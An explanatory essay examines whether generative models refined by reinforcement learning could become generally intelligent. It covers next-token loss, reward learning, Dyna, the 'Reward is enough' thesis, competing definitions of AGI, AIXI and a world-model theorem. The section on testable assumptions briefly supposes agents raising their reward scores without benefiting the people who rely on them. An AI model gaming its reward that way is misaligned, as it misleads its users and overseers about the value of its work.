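# Can Generative Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning Reach General Intelligence?

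## Generative models, reinforcement learning and general intelligence

A generative model learns the probability distribution of its data, so it can predict what comes next and produce new examples. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. One hypothesis holds that natural intelligence is, in outline, a generative model that a reinforcement learning loop continually refines, and that machines with the same design could become generally intelligent. The leading language models of 2026 roughly fit this description because developers first train them to predict text and then train them further by reward.

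Some people in the industry think such machines already exist. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him artificial general intelligence (AGI) was already here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Whether the hypothesis and the claim are true depends on what the terms mean.

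### Generative models

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, define a generative model as a family of distributions with adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's distribution is close to the unknown distribution that the data come from. The trained model can then generate new samples, with or without an input such as a question. The data may be images, sounds or a robot's sensor readings.

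For a language model the data are text, cut into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary that OpenAI's *gpt oss* models use has 201,088 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training text supplies the answer, and a number called the loss measures how badly the model predicted it. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

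L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the average, over the whole text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. If more training raises the middle probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.54. A model that gave all 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of 12.2 on any text. A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which is impossible for real text because most sentences could have continued in several ways.

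The model generates text by drawing a token from its predicted distribution, adding it to the text and predicting again.

Researchers often quote perplexity, the exponential of the loss. In the example it is about 2.2, as if the model were choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens at each step. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, also calls such a model a compressor. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so a model that predicts a text better can store it in less space. The three tokens above would take 3.3 bits. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from this one process.

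Learning to predict the next word can teach a model more than grammar. A model can only give a high probability to the correct token after "17 × 24 =" if it can do the multiplication or has memorized the answer, and much of what people write is like this. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers next-word prediction special because it demands considerable knowledge of the world and because a system that masters it can then do things it wasn't trained to do.

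Prediction is still improving, and faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. But the loss is an average in which the token that decides whether a proof is valid counts for as much as a comma, so a lower loss does not by itself show which abilities have improved.

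### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment interact in a loop. The agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent then updates how it chooses actions.

Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the state of the coins is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head turns up half the time, so the player should always guess one and can expect 50 cents a round. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads turn up in 64% of rounds, and a player who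 learns from the results will switch to guessing two without being told about the bias.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current systems, a neural network computes it. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation, and correct it whenever events turn out better or worse than predicted. Future rewards usually count for slightly less than present ones because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ, typically 0.9 or 0.99. If γ is 0.9, a player who always guesses one head with fair coins can expect a total of 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on, which comes to $5. This value is the same in every round because guesses do not affect the coins. But in chess, a move that wins a pawn now may lose the game twenty moves later, and a good value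 function will give the resulting position a low value well before the end.

The agent's objective is to find the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here r is the reward and E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π.

Eysenbach and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Reinforcement Learning*, contrast reinforcement learning with imitation. A programmer could record people playing Tetris and train a policy to give high probability to their moves. This is the language model's objective with moves in place of tokens, and the policy would only be as good as the recorded players. The reinforcement learning objective needs no recording because it scores the consequences of the agent's own behaviour. A designer can therefore set a task that nobody knows how to do, such as beating a grandmaster at chess, as long as there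 is a way to score the result. The drawback is that the agent learns only how well it did, not what it should have done instead.

One basic way to carry out the update, which Eysenbach and Zhang derive from the objective, is to let the policy act, weight each record of its behaviour by the total reward it earned, and train the policy to make the heavily weighted records more probable. This is very close to ordinary next-token training, except that the model generates the examples and each one is weighted by its reward.

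### Two ways of joining them

One approach uses the generative model as a world model for a separate policy. The world model predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions by estimating p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state given the current state and action. Engineers fit it to recorded experience, as they fit a language model to text. The policy then trains inside the world model or uses it to compare plans before acting. This is model-based reinforcement learning, and it makes most sense where real trials are scarce. Eysenbach and Zhang mention a nuclear fusion project that successfully applied to use a facility and got only a few seconds of operation. A learned simulator can run as many trials as the available computers allow, and in parallel.

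The weakness of forecasting with a world model is that errors compound. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step of a 100-step forecast right only 37% of the time.

The other arrangement makes the generative model itself the policy. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, so it is already a policy if the text is the state and the token is the action. Reward can train it further. The tokens may form an answer, a search query or a computer command, and the result of a query or command comes back as more text. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) surveys the move to agents of this kind from older ones, in which a handwritten program told the language model when to plan, when to use a tool and what to store. Those programs failed in situations their programmers had not foreseen.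 In the newer agents, reinforcement learning trains planning and tool use into the model's parameters.

A language model trained this way has no separate world model. Whatever it has learned about how the world responds is stored in the same parameters that choose its actions. Eysenbach and Zhang describe an intermediate design, in which a model learns from whole sequences of states, actions and rewards. Such a model can predict any of the three, and it becomes a policy when the user asks for the actions that go with a high reward.

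### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model learns to predict a very large body of text, which for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training data.

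Some developers then continue the same kind of training on a narrower selection of data, a stage Microsoft AI (2026) calls mid-training. For its model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI emphasized science, mathematics and code at this stage to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. According to Microsoft AI, these two stages give the model broad predictive competence and knowledge but do not determine how it should behave.

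In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good behaviour, such as questions with helpful answers, and train the model to imitate them. This works well for short exchanges, but examples of long tasks are harder to collect. As Sang and colleagues observe, a demonstration of how to write a research report would have to include the searching, the dead ends and the intermediate reasoning, and hardly anyone can supply many such demonstrations.

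Models are then trained with reinforcement learning, which takes two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to turn their preferences into a numerical reward, and the language model trains against that reward. This taught models to follow instructions and answer in ways people like. In the newer form, the model attempts a problem, often at great length, and the reward depends on a check of the final result. When the check is automatic, as with a proof checker or a software test, the reward is called verifiable. Sang and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 with showing that large-scale reinforcement learning could train a model to reason and plan, and DeepSeek's R1 with showing that rewards for outcomes were enough.

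Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. The update then makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. Because the algorithm compares answers within a group, it doesn't need a separately trained value function. But if all four answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the problem provides no training signal.

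A model's parameters generally stay fixed after release, so it can use what a user explains only while that information remains in the text it is reading or in notes that another program keeps.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

A small group of researchers used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for their goal in the 1990s, when, as one of them told Musser, people who talked about real thinking machines were considered nutcases. Since then, Musser writes, many people have come to use it for superhuman intelligence. But how general a system is differs from how well it performs. The first large language models were general but not very good, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic alone.

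Perhaps the most intuitive meaning of general intelligence is breadth across human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weights of 10% to ten broad abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human mental tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

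Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice. Some of the grading also depends on judgment, since people can mark the answers by hand. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so the zero for memory describes the systems of 2025.

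Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence. When a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to use general abilities to learn it. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He also distinguishes the system that learns, such as a training algorithm that learns to play games, from the "skill program" it produces, such as the finished network that plays one of them.

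In practice, it is hard to decide what to count as experience when judging how efficiently a system learns. ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the test Chollet proposed in 2019, puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. That is efficient learning if experience is counted from the start of the test, but it looks much less efficient if pretraining is included. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the internet first. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

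Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They drew this definition from what psychologists' definitions have in common, and made it exact with a formula that adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The definition doesn't require specific abilities. Memory, planning and reasoning matter only to the extent that they increase reward, and a machine could succeed by means that humans lack. Chollet objects to such a single absolute scale. He thinks we can sensibly assess only the range of tasks that matters to humans.

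### The theorem prover in the office

A hypothetical system can prove research-level theorems but cannot learn a new office job. On Monday a colleague shows it how the firm lays out its balance sheets, but it keeps making the same mistakes through Friday.

The example is exaggerated but not absurd. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workflow automation. The two percentages are not on the same scale, and a low score on office tasks could reflect poor use of software as easily as poor learning, but the gap is large. The AGI Society notes that, within days of the claims that AGI had arrived, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified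 it.

The imaginary system is not generally intelligent by the standard of breadth, however good its proofs are. They earn it at most the 10% for mathematics and some of the marks for reasoning. Its trouble in the office falls under memory storage, where one sample task is to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues do not test knowledge of particular jobs, so the system loses marks for failing to learn the job but not for starting without knowledge of it.

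By Chollet's standard, the theorems are weak evidence of intelligence until we know how much data and built-in knowledge the system needed to prove them. The office task is a better test because it is new and an ordinary person learns it from a few corrections. Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark. The system earns reward in environments that require proofs but little in those that resemble offices, so its overall score depends on how much weight the measure gives each kind.

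So far nobody would call the system fully general. But suppose its developers build ten thousand simulated offices and train it by reward until it does the original job well. Legg and Hutter would count the extra reward as greater intelligence. Chollet would say the system has gained one more skill, and has become more intelligent only if it can now learn the next unfamiliar job from little experience. Its breadth score might not change if it still forgets what it heard the day before.

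This matters for the hypothesis because AI companies train models by reward on more and more tasks. A sensible working definition of general intelligence is the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, or to learn them about as efficiently as people do. The range comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the concern with efficiency comes from Chollet. Under this definition, a system can qualify with skills gained through extensive training, provided they cover the whole range. That condition is demanding because firms keep creating new jobs and changing old ones, and each time developers will have to retrain a system that cannot learn efficiently.

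## The hypothesis and the assumptions it makes

The idea that prediction and reward could together produce general intelligence is more than thirty years old. Early versions were tested with small programs that navigated mazes. Since then, the claims about the idea have grown much faster than the evidence for it.

### From Dyna to the era of experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed a design called Dyna in 1990. It learns a policy, a value function and a world model at the same time. As Sutton explained in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the system takes an action, observes the next state and the reward, and corrects its world model. It then compares what happened with what it expected, using the error

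r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value function, s the state it left and s′ the state it reached. Suppose it leaves a square it values at 0.2 and, with no reward, reaches one it values at 0.8. With a discount of 0.9 the error is 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, so it raises its estimate for the first square and becomes more likely to repeat the move. Between real actions, Dyna makes the same updates for imaginary ones, with the world model supplying the outcomes.

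Sutton tried this in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Without imaginary practice, each trip added only one step to the route the system had learned, because value spread backwards from the goal one square at a time. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, the system had generally found the best route by its fourth trip.

Dyna did less well in a second experiment. After 3,000 steps Sutton opened a shortcut, but two of the three versions of Dyna kept taking the longer route. The third found the shortcut because Sutton had given it a bonus for actions it had not tried recently. Besides a world model and a reward, the system here needed something to make it check whether its model was out of date.

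Jürgen Schmidhuber was working on a similar design at the same time. His *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes two connected neural networks, a controller and a model that learned to predict all of the controller's next inputs, including pain and pleasure signals. The training algorithm then worked backwards through the model to find how to change the controller to reduce the pain signals. Schmidhuber also suggested giving the system extra reward whenever its model predicted wrongly, as a kind of curiosity. The results were modest. In a task that required balancing a pole on a moving cart, the system never kept the pole up indefinitely, and it did best when the researchers replaced the learned model with exact equations. Schmidhuber also warned that the model might overwrite what it had learned about one part of its environment while the controller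 was operating in another.

The boldest case for reward is *Reward is enough*, which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation ..." by an agent in an environment, meaning that the abilities exist because they help the agent get reward. In a passage that opens the textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, they infer that reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows these abilities, including perception, language, social intelligence and imitation. This inference is a large step, because we might be able to explain every ability of an animal by its usefulness and still be unable to produce those abilities by training something for reward.

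McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, reproduces its two main examples. The first is a squirrel that acts to minimize hunger. To do so, it must recognize good nuts, collect them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and bluff about them so that other animals don't steal the nuts. The second is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they go. It would also benefit from understanding conversation, which helps it predict future mess, and from persuading small children to make less of it. In both cases, one simple goal calls for many abilities because the environment is complicated.

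The McGill slides give two reasons for making reward, rather than prediction, the organizing principle. First, learning to predict provides no goal, so a system that forecasts perfectly still has no basis for choosing one action over another. Second, the world may be too complex to model completely, and a goal tells the agent which parts are worth modelling. A squirrel needs to predict where thieves will look, but it can ignore the shapes of clouds. According to the slides, next-word prediction has produced major advances in language, but is unlikely to lead to language used for a purpose and tied to other kinds of action.

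The point about goals is correct, but it matters less for language models than it seems. People with goals wrote the training text, and a model that predicts their words can imitate their choices. Pretraining has also given models a lot of knowledge without any goal to focus it.

"Reward is enough" (2021) does not specify how an agent should maximize reward. When asked why the paper had so little about internal models, Sutton replied that it was about the problem, not methods for solving it, and that an agent needs a model to get reward (AIhub, *What is AI?*, 2021). The hypothesis about generative models is more specific than the paper's because it also names the main part of the solution.

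*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) turned the thesis into a research programme. Agents trained by reinforcement learning had mastered games such as Go and StarCraft II, they write, but the method had not extended from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of real life. Training on human text then gave AI a wider range of abilities, they argue, but limited it to what people already know. They expect agents to get past this limit by learning mostly from their own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

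Silver and Sutton want four changes. Agents should have one long stream of experience instead of the mostly short conversations they have now. They should act on the world through more than dialogue with people. Their rewards should measure the consequences of their actions. For example, a language tutor's reward should depend on its students' exam results rather than an expert's opinion of the lesson beforehand. Finally, agents should plan with a world model that they keep correcting. This is close to Dyna with a much larger environment.

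Investors have taken the idea seriously. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026).

### Could it, will it, and when?

Someone who says that this approach leads to general intelligence may be making any of three claims:

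- Possibility: some system that combines a generative model with reinforcement learning could be generally intelligent.
- Scaling: today's methods will produce such a system if developers give them enough computation, data and training tasks.
- Timing: such a system will exist by a given date, say 2030.

People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another. The scaling claim implies the possibility claim, but not the reverse. The timing claim doesn't require scaling to be enough, since somebody might invent the missing method before the predicted date. And scaling might work in principle but take fifty years because of the cost.

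Sutton shows why the distinction matters. He has spent his career on the possibility claim, but he rejects scaling for language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence. His paper with Silver lies somewhere between the two claims. He and Silver believe that today's technology is already a strong enough foundation "with appropriately chosen algorithms", and they expect the work to lead to further inventions, which leaves a lot of room for new methods.

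The possibility claim is easy to defend if it puts no limit on resources. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent, combines prediction with reward, but no computer can run it. A generative model trained by reward would be of no practical interest if it needed more trials than there are atoms in the solar system. So the possibility claim is worth arguing about only if it is limited to systems that people could feasibly build and train.

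The three claims also need different evidence. If GPT-6 Astra fails at office work, that is evidence against the claim that scaling today's methods will be enough, though perhaps not strong evidence if the next model succeeds. It is only weak evidence against the claim that general intelligence is possible this way, because a different model of the same general kind might do better. A shortage of chips would matter for the claim about timing but hardly at all for the other two.

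### Seven assumptions

The argument from natural intelligence to general machines makes seven assumptions:

1. Brains fit the description: they learn a generative model and refine it by reinforcement learning.
2. Little else is essential to natural intelligence.
3. The machine versions of these two processes share what makes the brain's versions work.
4. Reinforcement learning adds abilities, and does not only select among those that the generative model already has.
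5. Usable rewards exist for enough tasks.
6. Abilities that a system learns from reward carry over to tasks for which it was never rewarded.
7. Learning can continue during use, at an affordable cost.

The first two assumptions are about brains. If both are true, combining prediction and reward is enough for general intelligence in brains, and the third assumption extends this conclusion to machines. This argument by analogy makes success more plausible, but the conclusion could be true even if the first two assumptions were false. If neuroscientists discovered that people also depend on a third learning process, engineers might want to copy it, but a machine might not need it. AlphaProof already proves theorems in a way that Silver and Sutton describe as quite different from a human mathematician's.

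The analogy can also fail even if brains fit the description perfectly. "Generative model" and "reinforcement learning" name very broad families of methods, so machines that fit the same description might still not reach general intelligence. For example, Dyna's table of maze squares and a language model with a trillion parameters both count as learned models.

The last four assumptions concern machines directly, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. If the cognitive work people do consisted of 1,000 kinds of task and developers could build good rewards for 300 of them, the system would have to manage the other 700 by carrying over what it learned, drawing on pretraining, or learning them on the job. If developers could build rewards for 990, very little would have to carry over. But the working definition of general intelligence also covers new tasks, for which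 nobody can build a reward in advance, so the sixth or seventh assumption must largely hold however well the fifth does.

The fourth assumption is not strictly necessary either. If the base model already had every ability a person has, even if unreliably, training would only need to select the right ones. The assumption is necessary for any abilities the model doesn't gain in pretraining.

It would be a mistake to estimate the hypothesis's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its seven assumptions, because not all of them are necessary and they are not independent of each other. For example, giving each assumption a probability of 80% would produce a misleading estimate of 21%.

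### Is the claim about reward too vague to test?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the thesis of "Reward is enough" "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He reads the paper as defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measuring success at goals by reward, and then explaining intelligence by the maximization of reward. He compares this to the explanation, given by a character in Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

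Roitblat worries that opposite observations would both fit the thesis, so neither would support it. For example, we can say that squirrels bluff about their nuts because bluffing protects food, or that they don't because it wastes energy they could use to find more. He borrows a related warning from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who objected to their colleagues' assumption that every trait evolved for a purpose. The curved triangles between the arches of St Mark's in Venice hold beautiful decorations, but they exist because arches leave gaps. Some abilities may likewise be by-products that no reward shaped.

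Sutton's interview with AIhub contains the best reply. He agrees that anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition", but he thinks the definition is useful. He appeals to the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes and why from how it does so. Reward belongs to the "what and why", which Sutton complains AI researchers have neglected while arguing for decades about the "how", such as whether to use neural networks or symbolic rules. The definition has also had practical benefits. According to the McGill slides, earlier Go programmers worked separately on shape, tactics and endgames, whereas AlphaGo's developers trained it to win, and it became good at all three.

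This is a good defence of reward as a way to state the problem. It also supports most of Roitblat's point, because no experiment can refute a definition. Experiments can still test whether a particular learner, with a particular reward and environment, acquires the abilities within a stated budget. Someone could train a kitchen robot for cleanliness alone in a home where people talk about dinner plans, and see whether it learns to use what they say. If it failed, a defender could always reply that the home was too simple or the training too short, so the experimenter has to set the home's complexity and the length of training in advance. Even the slides say that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not nearly rich enough.

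Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions that are already available, an objection that does not depend on vagueness. A mouse put in a cave, for example, will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. The designers of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, gave it the rules, the list of possible moves, a method for searching them and a setup for playing against itself, although it supposedly learned its games from scratch. He concludes that much of AlphaZero's intelligence came from people.

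Repeated selection can do more than this suggests. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the system gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, which is effectively never. If partial progress earns reward, and training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the system will find the whole solution about 35% of the time. Repeated selection has then given the system an ability it didn't have before. This works only if partial progress earns reward and the system sometimes gets each step right. The generative model helps with the second condition, since a language model can propose a huge variety of steps that no programmer listed.

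Roitblat's point about design is harder to answer. He says that a general intelligence must formulate problems for itself, but at present people formulate them when they choose the training tasks and write the checks that produce the rewards.

### What would count against each assumption

The argument with all seven assumptions escapes the charge of vagueness only if its supporters can say beforehand what would prove them wrong.

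Sutton claims that the brain chemical dopamine signals the error in the formula above, not reward itself. Observing that animals anticipate things and like rewards is not enough to support this claim. If it is true, dopamine should rise at the first sign of an unexpected reward and change little when a fully expected one arrives. Recordings that consistently showed another pattern, or widespread learning without any prediction error, would count against the first assumption.

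The claim that little else is essential would be weakened if some specific brain damage left people able to predict and learn from reward normally but unable to cope with new problems. But supporters can account for almost any missing ingredient by calling it part of reinforcement learning. For example, Sutton added a bonus for neglected actions to Dyna in 1990, and most researchers today would call that bonus ordinary exploration. Testing the claim therefore requires a fixed list of the ingredients it allows.

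There is already evidence against the third assumption for released language models. A brain keeps learning for life, but these models generally stop at release, as reflected in GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. The difference is serious if the brain's version works partly because it learns continuously, but it may be a feature of current products more than of the whole approach.

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by comparing a trained model with its base model. If the base model, given a reasonable number of attempts, solved every problem that the trained model solves, training would have made success more reliable without extending what the model could do.

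Silver and Sutton are confident that rewards are plentiful because so many things can be measured, including profits, exam results, heart rates and energy use. But a measurement is usable as a reward only if improving it improves the work. The fifth assumption would fail if, across large areas of ordinary employment, agents kept raising their scores without benefiting the people who relied on them. It could also fail if many goals could not be reduced to one number, as Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

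Carry-over is easier to test in principle. Developers could train a model in ten thousand simulated offices, then test it in one with different software, rules and business. If it did no better there than before the training, and the same happened in other fields, the sixth assumption would be false for that method. But the office must be new to the model, which is hard to guarantee for models trained on most of the internet.

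The seventh assumption is partly about cost. A system fails in the way that matters to a firm if teaching it a new procedure costs more than teaching an employee, or makes it worse at last month's procedure. Schmidhuber's warning about overwriting was an early description of the second problem. Faster computers would save some of the time and money this learning takes, but not all of it. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs trials in the real world, however quickly an AI designs it, and an agent that learns from the results must wait for them.

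## What mathematics shows about ideal agents and practical ones

If computation were unlimited, prediction and reward would be enough to define a nearly perfect agent. Marcus Hutter first described this agent, AIXI, in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that already knows how its environment behaves. AIXI replaces that knowledge with Ray Solomonoff's earlier method, an optimal way to predict data from an unknown source, provided the source follows some computable probability distribution.

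### Prediction and reward without limits

AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its environment. Each program takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI drops the programs that disagree with anything it has observed so far. It weights each of the others by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so one extra bit halves a program's weight. Together the weighted programs form a generative model, because they give a probability to whatever might happen next. AIXI then finds the policy that earns the most on average across them:

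π* = argmax_π Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(π, q)

The sum runs over the programs q that reproduce the agent's history, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. V(π, q) is the total reward that policy π would collect over the rest of the agent's life if q were the true environment. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, observes the result and recalculates.

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling them to add up to 1. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the first program is right and 0 if the second is. Action B gives 0.5 if the first is right and 1 if the second is. A's expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so AIXI picks A. If A then gives no reward, that rules out the first program and leaves all the weight on the second. A's expected reward is now 0 and B's is 1, so AIXI switches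 to B. Sutton had to give Dyna a bonus for trying neglected actions, but AIXI has no such bonus because its formula already includes the later reward that new information makes possible.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has almost the same form:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ ranges over all computable environments whose rewards sum to at most 1, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V is the agent's expected total reward. If the two programs above were the only environments, a policy that always chose A would score 0.125 and one that always chose B would score 0.094. A policy that could tell the environments apart before choosing would score 0.156. AIXI gets the highest possible score more or less by construction.

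This optimality is limited because a program's length depends on the programming language. If another language made the second program 4 bits long, A and B would tie, and at 3 bits AIXI would start with B. In pure prediction, enough data eventually outweighs the choice of language, but for an agent that acts, the choice can matter permanently. If the agent wrongly expects an action to be disastrous, it will never try it and so never discover the mistake. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some languages make AIXI behave very badly.

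### Why nobody can build AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computation would not solve AI by itself. It would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has defined those problems exactly. He offers AIXI as a definition of the AI problem.

No computer, however fast, can carry out the definition. It would have to find every program that reproduces the agent's history, and some programs run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. If a program has produced nothing for a billion steps, the computer cannot in general determine whether it will ever produce the right output.

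Hutter therefore proposed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per decision. He argues that it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. But its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is the length of about twelve characters of ordinary text. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need 40,000 years for one decision. A language model with a trillion parameters is a program of trillions of bits, far too long to find by exhaustive search. Developers instead gradually adjust the parameters of a single model, and AIXI's guarantees do not apply to the result. In 2011 Hutter, David Silver and three colleagues published a practical approximation of AIXI that replaced the set of all programs with a far smaller class of models.

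AIXI is also separate from its environment. Hutter models the two as machines that exchange messages but cannot read or change each other's working memory. A real agent's memory is part of its environment. An office agent may keep its notes on a server that a colleague can wipe, and a robot can drop a hammer on its own processor. AIXI cannot correctly represent an environment that contains it, because it considers only computable environments and one that contained AIXI would not be computable.

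Hutter's two machines also take turns, so the environment waits for however long the agent needs. "Reward is enough" assumes that the environment does not wait, and gives the example of a lion that may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run.

AIXI is still informative about the hypothesis. If an agent with unlimited computation had needed a third ingredient besides prediction and reward, practical agents would probably have needed it too. Judging from AIXI, the difficulties seem to come from limited computation, the choice of starting assumptions and the fact that the agent is part of the world it acts in.

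### Must a general agent have a world model?

AIXI has a model of its world because Hutter built one into it. Many practical agents learn a policy directly from reward, without a separate model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, such agents cannot become general without modelling the world, although some researchers have hoped they could.

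The environment in their theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state fully and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent follows a fixed rule without randomness and accepts goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, including choices between such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For any n above 1, a researcher can then work out the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. If P is a true probability and P̂ the researcher's estimate, then

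|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11, 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. So an agent that can pursue longer goals must have learned a more accurate model. Rare events are an exception, because the bound can be larger than the probability itself. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is 0.015, so the agent may have learned nothing about it.

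In the proof, a researcher offers the agent wagers. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. The researcher asks the agent to press it ten times and lets it bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent shows its choice by its first action. When k is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance. When k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A good agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k goes from 6 to 7, and the researcher can infer from this that the button works about two-thirds of the time. The agent could not have chosen well without that information, so its policy must contain it in some form.

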